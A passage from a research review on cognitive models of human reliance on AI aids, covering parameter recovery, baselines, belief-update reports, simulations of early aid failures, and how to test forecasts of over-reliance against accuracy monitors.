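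In some models, different parameter values give exactly the same predictions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues give a memory of age $\Delta t$ an activation of $-\lambda \ln \Delta t$, where $\lambda$ is the decay rate. Their simulated person recalls it only if this is at least a threshold $\rho$, so the person recalls every case up to an age of $e^{-\rho/\lambda}$. As they describe the model, similarity then determines how much each recalled case counts. A decay of 0.5 with a threshold of −1 therefore gives the same answers as a decay of 1 with a threshold of −2, since both keep cases up to about 7.4 time steps old. A modeller can estimate how far back the person remembers, but not the decay rate separately from the threshold.

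It is also hard to fit a model to someone who always makes the same choice. If a person has used the aid on all of 50 trials, every model setting that keeps the aid's expected reliability well above 0.80 fits almost perfectly. An observer worried about over-reliance will want to predict what this kind of person will do, but their choices provide the least evidence about what would make them stop. Response times might help, because ACT-R assumes that people retrieve more active memories faster. In the five-outcome example, ACT-R's equation implies that recalling a success takes 20% less time when the failure came first than when it came last.

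Starting beliefs are also hard to estimate, because their influence fades. At a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, a starting instance has about 11% of the total weight on trial six but only 1% on trial 51. A log that begins after someone has used an aid for months contains almost no information about what they believed at first.

Modellers can expose these problems before collecting data by running a recovery test. They choose known settings, simulate a person who makes as many choices as the real participants will, and fit the model to the simulated choices. If the estimates are not close to the known settings, estimates from real people in the same experiment are not trustworthy. Modellers can test whole models in the same way, by simulating people who follow one learning rule and checking whether the fitting procedure picks that rule over its rivals.

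*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gives an example of a convincing result, though its task did not involve relying on an aid. People and language models gathered evidence and then drew a conclusion from it. The model's parameters were recovered well from simulated data, and most had distinct effects. For example, lowering one parameter worsened only the conclusions, while lowering two others worsened only the gathering of evidence. In all 38 comparisons, the fitted model predicted held-out choices better than each agent's own choice frequencies did.

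Such checks are not yet routine for individuals. MathPsych's *Poster Session* (2026) includes a proposed workflow for Bayesian models that combines recovery tests with validation of individual estimates. To the presenters' knowledge, nobody had yet integrated the established tools this way.

### The predictors a model has to beat

The test choices should come after the choices used for fitting. If a modeller instead tests on choices taken at random from the middle of a record, the settings will have been fitted partly to what the person did just afterwards, which would not be available for a real forecast. With 100 choices, the modeller might estimate the settings from the first 60, hold them fixed, and predict the last 40 one at a time, giving the model each new outcome before it predicts the next choice.

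A high score on the last 40 trials means little until the modeller knows how well simpler methods do. One simple method predicts that the person will repeat their last choice, and another predicts from their average reliance rate. Which is more accurate depends on the person. Suppose two people each use an aid on 90 of 100 trials, so predicting "use" every time is right 90% of the time for both. The first person refuses the aid on ten separate occasions, each time just after it fails. Predicting a repeat is wrong each time this person refuses and each time they return, so it is right only about 80% of the time, while a rule that responds to failures could be right every time. The second person refuses ten times in a row and then goes back to using the aid. Predicting a repeat is right 98% of the time for this person, so a learning model could improve on it only by predicting when the two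 switches happen.

A modeller should therefore report both the model's overall score and how well it predicts switches. Predicting switches well is not enough alone, because a model that predicted a switch on every trial would get all of them right.

The third model to compare against is a statistical predictor trained on logs, such as a regression or a neural network that takes recent outcomes, recent choices and the features of the case as input. It makes no assumptions about memory, and it can learn from thousands of other users. If it predicts a new person's choices better than an instance-based model given the same information, those choices follow some pattern that the instance-based model does not capture.

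Claims of high accuracy are hard to judge without these comparisons. In *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans*, a Carnegie Mellon news article (Bittel, 2026), Gonzalez says that her group's models may start near chance for a new person. After a few dozen decisions in some controlled tasks, they have reached "up to 95 percent alignment" with that person's choices. But many people settle on one option by then, and if someone chooses the same option 95% of the time, always predicting that option is 95% accurate without a model of memory. The article gives no baseline and does not connect the figure to reliance on AI.

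Small improvements over a baseline also take a lot of data to establish. Suppose a model predicts 84% of a person's choices and the baseline predicts 80%, where only the model is right on 8% of trials and only the baseline is right on 4%. Researchers would need nearly 600 held-out choices for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few people will supply that many, so researchers have to fit each person separately and combine the test results across people.

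### When reported beliefs do not move

Because few choices are informative, some researchers ask people for a rating after every trial. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) show why ratings from 0 to 100 have less of an advantage over choices between two options than they appear to. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 10 decisions in each of three tasks (grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images), for 7,200 trials in all. On each trial, people saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, found out whether it was correct, and then rated how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

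The reported belief did not change after 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than five points after 76.4%. Predicting that people will repeat their last rating is therefore a hard baseline to beat, and Guo and Yang's test did not include it.

Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in reports with a Bayesian benchmark, a version of the counting rule that treats the starting belief as a certain number of earlier outcomes. On average, reports moved about half as far as the benchmark (slope 0.494), but among reports that moved at all, the slope was 0.949. The average therefore mixes many reports that did not move with fewer that moved about as far as the benchmark, and does not describe a typical person adjusting half as much as they should on every trial.

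The exact slopes are somewhat uncertain because the benchmark depends on how firmly each person held their starting belief. Biswas and colleagues inferred this for about two-thirds of the task records they classified, using answers to earlier questions about how one success or failure would change the person's mind. For the rest, they assumed the starting belief carried as much weight as 10 outcomes. Assuming 20 instead would nearly halve the benchmark's first update for those people, so the same reports would look almost twice as responsive.

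An unchanged report does not prove an unchanged belief. Someone may learn from an outcome but round to the nearest ten, ignore changes that seem too small to report, or be too tired to move the slider. Suppose a perfect Bayesian starts at 80%, with a belief worth 10 outcomes, sees four successes, and always rounds to the nearest ten:

| | Start | After 1 success | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
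| Belief | 80% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| Report | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

The belief changed every time, but three of the four reports stayed the same. The fourth report changed by 10 points when the belief changed by only 1.1. Rounding can therefore hide some changes in belief and exaggerate others. This is one reason not to treat the slope of 0.949 as evidence that people update almost perfectly once they decide to update, and Biswas and colleagues do not interpret it that way.

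Some of the other results count against the idea that people's reports stayed the same because they had nothing to learn. People whose reports never changed in 30 trials saw outcomes as far from their stated beliefs as other people did. Their reports also ended further from the AI's true accuracy, with an average error of 0.295 compared with 0.211 for the others. But these people may have learned without moving the slider, so this result doesn't show whether their beliefs also stayed the same.

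Fitting a model to such ratings can produce misleading parameters. When a report changed, it moved about 19% of the way to the new outcome, much as it would under a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2. Including the two-thirds of reports that did not change pulls the estimated rate well below that, to a value that describes neither kind of trial. In an instance-based model, the same mostly unchanged ratings might produce a very low decay or a starting belief that outweighs experience. These settings could then fail to predict the person's choices. For example, suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone and rounds their ratings to the nearest ten. They would report 80% whether they expected an aid to be right 78% or 82% of the time, but the standard choice rule predicts that they would refuse the aid in the first case and use it in the second.

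Flat reports may also help explain why a model with no learning fitted many people best in some of Strickland and colleagues' groups. Some of those people may have changed their minds, but too little for them to report it.

Biswas and colleagues also fitted a range of learning rules to each person's ratings in each task. A model in which the rating never changes scored best most often, in 233 of 656 cases (36%). A rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news scored best in 26%. The scoring criterion penalises each adjustable parameter, which gives the no-change model an advantage because it has none. With 10 ratings and the usual form of this penalty, a one-parameter rule needs a squared error about 21% lower than the no-change model's to match its score, and a two-parameter rule needs one about 37% lower.

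These labels are uncertain because ten ratings are evidently too few to diagnose how a particular person learns. In recovery tests, Biswas and colleagues simulated 25 records from each of seven rules and checked how often the fitting procedure identified the right rule. It did so for 60% of the no-change records, 48% of those from a rule that updates only when the evidence is strong enough, and 40% of those from the good-and-bad-news rule. For each of the other four rules, it was right for 4 to 16% of records.

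Biswas and colleagues suggest modelling the report as a separate step, with one part for whether anything changes, one for the size of the change and one for how a belief becomes a rounded answer. Data on choices would also help. If someone stops using an aid after a failure but still rates it at 80%, either their belief changed and their rating didn't, or something other than belief changed their choice. The reanalysis did not model beliefs, reports and choices together, so it does not distinguish between these explanations.

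### Whether the predictor needs a theory of memory

A modeller may not need activation and blending if a predictor trained on logs predicts well enough. Gonzalez and Heidari argue that AI has to emulate human cognitive processes for people and AI to complement each other in changing situations. In *Cognitive AI*, Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues make the practical argument that a conventional AI system gives advice and leaves the person to work out how far to trust it, whereas a system with a model of the person's memory and reasoning could adjust its advice to that person. They also want to combine instance-based learning with machine learning to predict who will stay engaged with a public health programme. They hope to do better than a standard neural network for sequences, but do not report having done so.

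*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*, a reply to Gonzalez and Heidari, objects that AI trained on records of human behaviour already learns the regularities in how people decide, so the distinction between cognitive and data-driven AI matters little in practice. It also objects that a useful partner should make up for human noise and bias instead of reproducing them. The reply proposes judging systems by how well the team performs, whatever theory the systems are based on.

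The second objection applies to an AI that makes decisions or gives advice, but it is much weaker against a model that has to reproduce people's mistakes to forecast them. The assistant that uses the forecast can still compensate for those mistakes. Even according to the reply, people and AI should model each other's relevant features, as long as nobody insists on copying the mechanism.

The first objection is about prediction, so researchers can test it on held-out choices. There is little evidence on reliance so far. The hidden Markov model of Li and colleagues beat three machine-learning methods, but small samples such as theirs favour models that already have a lot of structure. The machine-learning methods were also trained from scratch, whereas the reply concerns systems that have already learned from large amounts of human behaviour. The hidden Markov model isn't a theory of memory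 either, so its success provides little evidence for activation and blending.

An explicit model could still be worth having if it predicted only as well as its rival, because it can be used to explain each prediction. A refusal to rely on the AI might be traced to a recent failure, whose effect will fade, or to a low starting belief that needs correcting, and these call for different help. But this advantage depends on the recovery tests, because if several combinations of decay, noise and starting belief fit a person equally well, we can't tell which explanation is right.

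In *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, Gonzalez and Malloy propose several ways of combining cognitive models with machine learning, such as using cognitive models to generate human-like data for training machine-learning systems. Conversely, *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses Centaur, a large model trained on human behaviour, to find choices that a simpler cognitive model fails to predict. A language model then revises the simpler model to account for them. In a task where people weighed several attributes of each option, the revised models remained interpretable and predicted choices about as well as the randomness in people's behaviour allows. Researchers could try the same procedure on reliance, using a predictor trained on logs to find the choices that an instance-based model fails to predict.

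## Forecasting what happens when the aid or its display changes

Designers often need to know how people will respond to a change before anyone has worked with it. An update may make the aid err more often, or a new screen may show less about when it errs. A predictor trained on logs from before the change has no examples of how people behave after it. A memory model can still produce a forecast because its equations specify how any sequence of outcomes changes a person's expectations.

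Lebiere and colleagues made such forecasts with the COBALT model, in which simulated people choose between a fast aid that is right on 70% of trials and a slower Commander who is always right. They kept the settings and starting instances that had roughly reproduced 16 participants' average choices and changed only the task, altering the cues on the screen in some runs and when an assistant failed in others. They ran 20 simulated people through each version and compared the results with the original, or baseline, runs.

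This method assumes that people will treat the new conditions as they treated the old ones. The simulated people keep every memory after the change, whereas a real person who hears about an update might treat the aid as new and ignore their experience with the old version. People may also misread a cue they have never seen before. Lebiere and colleagues mention this risk but did not simulate it. They present their simulations as an inexpensive way to find hypotheses worth testing on people.

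### Changing the cues on the screen

In one set of runs, some simulated people spent 143 trials with a single cue, either the age of the data or the number of sensors, and then moved to a display with both. Simulated people who saw both cues from the start chose the aid on about half of the trials where it was going to fail, while those who switched displays chose it on almost 60%. The group that switched also had a lower PPP (the share of uses in which the aid was right) and NPP (the share of refusals in which the aid would have been wrong), each by a few points.

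The extra errors come from memories of the first display. A memory from the age-only display might record that the data were 10 hours old and the aid was right, but nothing about sensors. When the new display shows 10-hour-old data from a single sensor, the aid is certain to fail, but the old success still resembles the case and counts in the aid's favour. These memories lose influence slowly. If memories are weighted only by how old they are, with a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the first display's trials hold 69% of the total weight 20 trials after the switch, half after about 54 trials, and 31% after 143.

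Moving from two cues to one had the opposite effect on NPP. The counts in this table are approximate and follow from the percentages that Lebiere and colleagues report:

| Display | Chose the aid | NPP | Refused, aid right | Refused, aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, from the start | 72% | 0.47 | 21 | 19 |
| Age, after both cues | 85% | 0.65 | 8 | 14 |
| Number, from the start | 67% | 0.49 | 24 | 23 |
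| Number, after both cues | 82% | 0.74 | 7 | 19 |

Lebiere and colleagues describe this as a much more targeted use of the Commander, though the results were mixed. The simulated people made about two-thirds fewer needless refusals, but they also avoided fewer of the aid's failures because they refused it less often overall. On balance, the change still saves about 0.2 seconds per trial with the age cue and 0.4 with the number cue, based on the search times in the model's starting instances (3 seconds when the aid is right, 15 when it is wrong and 8 with the Commander).

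A likely reason is that more of the memories the simulated people carried over favoured using the aid. When they had both cues, they had chosen it mainly in conditions that suited it.

Practice may explain part of the gain, because people who switched displays had completed 143 more trials than those in the baseline. A fair comparison group would spend those trials on the same single-cue display. In the longer runs, which started with a single cue and continued with three blocks of 143 trials with both, PPP reached 0.84 and NPP 0.93, compared with 0.81 for each in the baseline. Lebiere and colleagues count this as a lasting benefit of training on one display before moving to another, but extra practice with two cues might have been enough to produce it.

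The forecast for a single cue also starts where the baseline model is weakest. Real participants already had a much higher NPP than the model there, so they may have less room to improve.

### Why early failures reduce use the most

In other runs, the aid's performance changed while the cues stayed the same, as might happen if a fault affected the aid but not the information on the screen. In the first version, whenever a simulated person chose the aid and it would otherwise have been right, it had a 10% chance of failing. Lebiere and colleagues put its overall reliability at about 63%. In two other versions, they raised the chance of an extra failure to 30% but confined it to the first or the middle third of the trials, to keep the planned number of failures the same.

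The table shows how often the simulated people chose the slower Commander, including two versions with other early changes:

| Change | Age | Number | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Extra failures of the aid, spread out | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra failures of the aid, first third | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Extra successes of the aid, first third | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Failures of the Commander, first third | 10% | 15% | 10% |

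Extra failures in the middle third had much the same effect as spread-out ones.

Spread-out failures reduce use because they add memories of the aid failing when the cues looked good. These memories raise the blended search time for the aid, so in close cases the Commander becomes the better choice by that estimate. Lebiere and colleagues consider this shift quite rational because it is roughly proportional to the loss of reliability. With both cues on the screen, however, the best policy has not changed. The aid is still right on 90% of trials with good cues and takes an average of 4.2 seconds, about half the Commander's time. Even at the 30% failure rate, it would average 6.6 seconds on those trials, so any extra refusals there are under-reliance.

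Early failures do more damage than later ones because few successes have accumulated to offset them, even though they are the oldest memories by the last trial and would matter least if only recency counted. To show the difference with a simplified calculation, suppose a person ignores the cues, has no starting instances and uses the aid on every trial, with a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1. Given the search times above, the aid is worth choosing only if its expected reliability exceeds 58%.

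When failures come early, the aid is right only 49% of the time in the first third of the trials. The person's expectation averages 49% during that period and does not rise back above 58% until about trial 63. When failures come in the middle third, memories of the first 48 trials limit the drop, and the average expectation is below 58% for only about 27 trials. When failures are spread out, the expectation averages 63% throughout.

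The simulated people in COBALT could also stop using the aid, which prolongs the effect of early failures. Someone who turns to the Commander after the first third sees fewer of the aid's later successes, so the early failures remain a large share of what they remember. The result for the middle third supports this account. Lebiere and colleagues conclude from it that early failures do more harm because trust has not yet formed, not because the failures come close together.

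### Early successes and an unreliable alternative

Unusually good early performance can also cause problems. When extra successes in the first third raised the aid's overall reliability from 70% to 77%, the simulated people chose the Commander less often, mainly on trials where the aid was likely to fail. With both cues on the screen, every extra success has to occur on a trial whose cues predict failure. A simulated person then remembers, for instance, that the aid was right with 30-hour-old data, and this memory keeps favouring the aid on old data after the extra successes stop. A pilot period with unusually easy cases might lead real users to over-rely on an aid in the same way.

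Use of the aid rose most when the Commander was made unreliable in the first third, although the aid had not improved. The simulated people avoided the Commander even after he had recovered. Their PPP fell by about 0.06 because they used the aid in poor conditions. They also saw it fail more often, and their estimate of its reliability dropped by 3 to 8 points, depending on the display. In this forecast, reliance on the aid rises even though trust in it falls, because the choice depends on how the aid compares with the alternative. A designer who tracked only users' ratings of the aid would wrongly predict that its use would fall.

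### A conflict over the effect of early failures on trust

Lebiere and colleagues write that early failures significantly lowered the model's estimate of the aid's reliability with every display. Their own table of estimates contradicts this:

| Version | Age | Number | Text | Graphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Spread-out failures | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
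| Early failures | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Middle failures | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

After early failures, the estimates are above the baseline with all four displays, but only the rise with the age cue is clear. Differences of one or two points could be chance with only 20 runs per display. The estimates are also higher after early failures than after spread-out ones in three of the four columns.

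The figures in the table are plausible under the memory equations because the model gives its estimate at the end, when the early failures have faded from memory. By then, simulated people who still use the aid may be choosing it mostly in good conditions. If the table is right, people who had a bad start would rate the aid as highly as anyone else but use it much less, and a trust survey would miss their under-reliance, which it would detect if the written description is right instead. Rerunning the model with a few thousand simulated people would show which is correct.

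### What people do after early and late failures

Lebiere and colleagues left their forecasts to be tested in later experiments with people, but no direct test seems to have been published. Other researchers, using different tasks, have varied when an aid fails, and their results seem to conflict.

Two studies found that early errors reduced reliance more than late ones. In two experiments, *When Algorithms Err* (2023) compared a large error soon after people began using a predictive algorithm with one after extended use. The early error caused a large, lasting drop in reliance, while the late one caused a smaller, temporary drop. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving an AI's advice. Reliance dropped significantly after an early error but not after a late one. Self-reported trust dropped after both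 and recovered quickly.

Two studies that asked for ratings at the end found the reverse. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, showed 53 people the same six videos of a robot fetching furniture parts, in one of three orders. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the failures last rated their trust in the robot at 2.59 on average, compared with 3.68 when the failures came first and 3.65 when they came in the middle. The ratings people gave after each video were similar on average in all three groups, so the difference arose when they looked back on the whole series.

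Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images labelled by an AI. Most groups saw one error. Trust averaged 3.01 out of 5 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the AI made a severe error on the last image, such as one that might have led to deaths in a military setting. The COBALT model does not directly represent this effect of severity, because its simulated people learn only whether the aid was right and how long the search took.

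The memory equations can produce both patterns. At a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, expected reliability is 0.56 when a failure follows two successes and 0.81 when it follows ten successes. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would stop using the aid in the first case and keep using it in the second. A rating given at the end depends more on how recent the failure was. In the five-outcome example, expected reliability was 0.69 when the failure came last and 0.86 when it came first.

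Bayesian counting predicts the first pattern but not the second, because order does not affect its final estimate. A delta rule predicts the second but not the first, because a failure lowers a high estimate more than a low one. These results give instance-based learning some support, but not much, because the two patterns come from different tasks and different people.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found no effect of failure timing on trust. They had 40 people ride in a driving simulator and asked them eight times during each drive how much they trusted the system. In the last of three drives, the car swerved strongly into the next lane twice, either early or late. Trust fell by 31% when the swerves came early and 35% when they came late.

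With 20 people per group, this result is compatible with an early failure doing up to about 12 points more damage than a late one, or a late failure doing up to about 19 points more than an early one. The drivers had also already completed two 15-minute drives. Ebinger and colleagues told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but if the drivers carried their memories over anyway, even the early failure came after considerable experience.

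### When people stop using the aid, they stop learning about it

An early failure should lose its influence as successes accumulate. One possible explanation for a lasting effect like the one in *When Algorithms Err* is that people avoid an option after a bad experience with it, so they don't find out if their impression was wrong. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. An overly favorable impression is more likely to be corrected because it leads to more use.

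*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows mathematically that people need not give up an option completely for this to happen. It is enough that they try it less often. An invented example makes the point. Suppose many people use an aid that is right 70% of the time, and each person's estimate is simply the share of successes they have seen. Everyone whose first use succeeds goes on to use it four more times, and their estimates average

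$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.7}{5} = 0.76$$

The average over everyone depends on what the other 30% do after their first use fails:

| Further uses after a first failure | Average estimate in this group | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

The underestimate in the example comes entirely from who keeps using the aid, since nobody forgets anything or gives failures extra weight. Researchers have used the same effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and experiments on individuals support it.

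COBALT meets the conditions for this effect, since a person who chooses the Commander does not find out whether the aid would have been right. Yet both the participants and the model overestimated the aid's reliability, because the cues led them to choose it when it was likely to succeed. Someone who avoids the aid after an unlucky run of failures underestimates it. The same person could overestimate the aid overall and underestimate it on the kind of case where it once failed them.

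Fading memory may lead a person back to an aid they have stopped using, but not in every case. After four successes and a late failure, the aid's expected reliability rises from 0.69 towards 0.80 while it goes unused, which may be enough for the person to try it again. After two successes and three failures, it settles at 0.40 however long the person waits. In that case, without the random noise in the model, a person who is right 80% of the time alone would never return to the aid, even if the three failures were a fluke.

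Avoidance may also explain why, in *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of errors no longer mattered much when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. Someone who can adjust a prediction has less reason to abandon the algorithm after an error and may keep learning from it. An experimenter could test this conjecture by recording how much each person kept using the algorithm after an early error.

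### Rare failures and slow reactions to a decline

People who keep using an aid can misjudge it in the other direction, because those who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. Gonzalez contrasts this with prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between described risks, which predicts that people give rare events too much weight. A user who reads that an aid fails in 2% of cases may therefore be more cautious than one who has learned the failure rate by using it.

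Part of the reason is that many people have not yet experienced the rare event. After 50 uses of an aid that fails 2% of the time, 36% of users will have seen no failures. The model's temperature can also contribute by reducing the weight of the failures people remember.

Suppose an aid saves 5 seconds on 98% of cases and adds 5 minutes on the other 2%. On average it adds 1.1 seconds per case, so people would do better without it. If a person's first 49 uses succeed and the fiftieth fails, the effect of that failure depends on the model's settings. At a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the failure holds 8% of the weight in memory, and the person stops using the aid. At a temperature of 0.354, with repeated outcomes sharing an instance, the failure holds only 0.1%, so the person still expects to save 4.7 seconds and keeps over-relying on the aid.

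The same setting determines how quickly a simulated person reacts when a good aid gets worse. Suppose an aid has been right 200 times in a row and then, after an update, fails on every other case. The person keeps using it until its expected reliability falls below their own 80%:

| Model | Cases before the person stops |
|---|---|
| Delta rule, rate 0.2 | 1 to 3 |
| Instance-based, temperature 1 | about 40 |
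| Instance-based, temperature 0.354 | about 260 |

Over those 260 cases, the person would make about 78 more errors than if they had worked alone. A delay that long seems implausible for people who get clear feedback. The students whose data Strickland and colleagues modelled noticeably changed their estimates of the automation's reliability after a single outcome, although having to give an estimate after every case may have kept their attention on the latest one. A temperature low enough to reproduce people's neglect of rare failures may therefore make the model react more slowly than people do to a lasting decline. Modellers could test this by estimating the temperature from people's choices while an aid is stable, then checking whether the same value predicts when those people stop using it after it deteriorates.

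## Testing whether a forecast is early enough to act on

An instance-based model may predict that someone will keep relying on a deteriorating aid for 40 more cases or for 260, depending on one setting. Even a correct forecast is useful only if it comes before a supervisor would have spotted the problem by counting errors.

### What the forecast has to contain

A model of a person's learning predicts what they expect of the aid, or how likely they are to use it next. Suppose it gives a 95% chance that someone will follow the aid on the next case. If that person is right 75% of the time alone, following the aid is sensible if it is right 90% of the time but a mistake if it is right only 50% of the time. Judging whether the predicted behaviour is a mistake therefore requires a separate estimate of the aid's current reliability.

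Calling the behaviour over-reliance also takes an estimate of how well the person does alone. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, combine these quantities in a definition of over-trust:

$$P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{man} > P_{auto}$$

$P_{trust}$ is the reliability a person expects of the aid, and $\hat{P}_{man}$ is the accuracy they expect of themselves. $P_{auto}$ and $P_{man}$ are the true accuracies of the aid and the person. People over-trust an aid when they think it is better than they are ($P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man}$) but it is actually worse ($P_{auto} < P_{man}$). They under-trust it when they think it is worse but it is actually better. Okamura and Yamada do not ask people for $P_{trust}$ or $\hat{P}_{man}$. They take a person's choice to use the aid as a sign that $P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man}$.

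That works for a choice the person has already made. A forecast can put a prediction in its place and add up the cost. If the person's accuracy alone is $a$ and the aid's current reliability is $r$, the expected number of extra errors over the next $n$ decisions is

$$L = (a - r)\sum_{k=1}^{n} P_k$$

where $P_k$ is the predicted probability that the person uses the aid $k$ decisions from now. A supervisor might warn anyone whose expected loss exceeds, say, two errors. When the aid is the better of the two, the loss comes from refusals, so the formula becomes $r - a$ times the expected number of refusals.

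This loss is different from the gap between the reliability a person expects and the aid's actual reliability. Someone who expects an aid to be right 75% of the time when it is right 60% of the time overestimates it by 15 percentage points, but loses nothing if they have stopped using it. An alarm based only on the gap would keep sounding even though the person was no longer relying on the aid.

### How long people stay with a worse aid

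Suppose an aid's reliability falls from 90% to 60%, and the person is right 75% of the time alone. Until now they have used the aid on every case and believed, correctly, that it was right 90% of the time. They learn each outcome at once. Under a delta rule with learning rate $\alpha$, their average belief $n$ decisions after the fall is

$$0.60 + 0.30\,(1-\alpha)^n$$

They would do better alone from the first of these decisions, but they keep using the aid until their belief drops below 75%. Each use until then adds an average of 0.15 errors.

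| How the person learns | Decisions until average belief falls below 75% | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, rate 0.1 | 7 | 1 |
| Delta rule, rate 0.02 | 35 | 5 |
| Instance-based, after 50 earlier cases | 21 | 3 |
| Instance-based, after 200 earlier cases | 75 | 11 |

The instance-based rows use a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1. A longer good record slows the instance-based learner but would not affect the delta-rule learner, so the forecaster needs both the right learning rule and the right settings.

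These figures are also averages, and when each person stops depends partly on luck. At a learning rate of 0.1, two failures in a row would lower a belief of 90% to below 75%. About one person in six would see those two failures immediately after the fall and stop, and just over half would stop within six decisions. Others would happen to see more successes and continue for much longer. Even a perfect model of how someone learns can therefore predict only a range of dates when they will stop.

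### When accuracy alone would show the problem

A plain accuracy monitor can be very simple. It keeps a score that starts at zero, rises by 3 after each wrong decision and falls by 1 after each right one, but never goes below zero. When the score reaches a fixed limit, the monitor raises an alarm. Quality-control engineers use scores of this kind, called cumulative sum charts, to catch faults in production. For a person who keeps using the aid, the averages are:

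| Alarm limit | Decisions between false alarms at 90% accuracy | Decisions to an alarm after accuracy falls to 60% | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 515 | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 2,505 | 17.5 | 2.6 |

This takes far fewer than the 100 decisions that a supervisor needed in the example with routine and unusual cases, because accuracy falls by 30 points instead of 14 and the monitor starts with a known normal accuracy.

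With a limit of 9, the monitor raises its alarm about 22 decisions before the slower delta-rule learner would stop unprompted. If the learner responds at once, the alarm prevents more than three of the five extra errors. A forecast made at the moment of the fall would prevent about two more. For the faster learner, even a perfect forecast could prevent only one error, because that learner usually stops before the monitor raises an alarm.

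The monitor may also alert the supervisor to fast learners who have already corrected their mistake. Once they have sensibly gone back to working alone, their accuracy is 75%, still below the old 90%. At that level, the score reaches 9 and triggers the alarm after an average of 34 decisions.

Human data suggest that a sudden, severe failure leaves even less time for a forecast. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) deliberately lowered the quality of an AI's help partway through a task. People made an advantageous final move on 69.6% of the ten trials before the change, on 20.8% of the first five trials after it, and on 32.8% of the next five. Their unaided first answers showed no comparable fall, so the damage was in how they used the AI's help. If everyone performed at the average and the trials were independent, an alarm triggered by one or fewer advantageous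 moves in five would have caught about 72% of people within five trials after the change, with a false alarm in about 3% of earlier blocks of five.

A forecast also needs information that the monitor doesn't have. When a person follows the aid on every case, their record of right and wrong decisions is identical to the aid's. If the forecaster estimates the aid's reliability from that record, the estimate can't reveal a fall any sooner than the accuracy monitor can. Adding a model of the person's memory doesn't change this. Any lead time has to come from other information, such as tests of an update before its release, a visible change in working conditions, or other users' results. If 100 people each make one decision with the aid, a fall in its accuracy from 90% to 60% raises the expected number of failures from 10 to 40, which a supervisor would almost certainly notice.

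Indirect signs of reliability are riskier. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed completed sessions in which language models became less accurate as a conversation grew. Two measures of answer quality rose while accuracy fell. A consistency measure fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy had been lost. A forecaster who relied on any of these measures would have judged the person's trust against the wrong standard.

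A forecast can help most with under-reliance. Suppose the person has stopped using the aid, and a repair then restores its accuracy to 90%. Their own accuracy stays at 75%, so monitoring it would not reveal that they now make 15 more errors per 100 decisions than they would with the aid. Under the delta rule, their belief about the aid stops changing once they stop using it, so they never return to it. A forecaster who learns of the repair from other users could identify this loss at once.

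### A fair test

A convincing test needs new participants and a forecast fixed in advance, including the method of estimating the aid's reliability and the level of expected loss that triggers a warning. Each participant would first do some cases alone, to measure their own accuracy, and then work with an aid whose reliability varies a little, because people who always use a steady aid provide too little evidence about how they learn. The modeller would then stop adjusting the model's settings.

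In the main part, the aid would get worse at a randomly chosen moment for half of the participants and stay the same for the other half. Without the second group, a system that warned everyone all the time would appear to catch every problem. Another group, whose aid breaks down and then recovers, would test forecasts of under-reliance.

The first round of testing should record warnings without showing them to users. If someone stops using the aid because of a warning, the over-reliance it predicted never happens, and nobody can tell whether the warning worked or was false. A second round could randomly assign people to see the warnings or not, which would show whether an early warning reduces errors.

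The most important results from the silent round are lead time, false alarms and missed cases. Lead time is the time between the forecast's warning and the accuracy monitor's alarm for the same person. False alarms should include warnings about people whose aid was still good and, counted separately, warnings about people who were about to stop using the aid anyway. Missed cases are people who kept using the worse aid without a timely warning. If the true share of missed cases is near 20%, the experimenter would need roughly 60 people who over-rely to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points.

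Lead times are comparable only if the forecast and the monitor raise false alarms equally often, since making either one more sensitive produces earlier warnings but more false alarms. At a limit of 9, the monitor would raise a false alarm for roughly one person in six over 100 decisions with a good aid. The modeller should use earlier data to set the forecast to the same false-alarm rate.

Evaluators should also compare the forecast with a notice sent to everyone as soon as the aid becomes less reliable than the average person. This notice uses the same outside information but no model of the individual. If it prevents as many errors as the forecast, the model of memory has not helped prevent errors. The model could still be useful if needless warnings annoy people or lead them to ignore later ones, because it could identify who will adapt without help.

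### Warnings based on choices already made

No published study appears to have run a test like this for an instance-based model or any other model of reliance, though several have tested parts of it.

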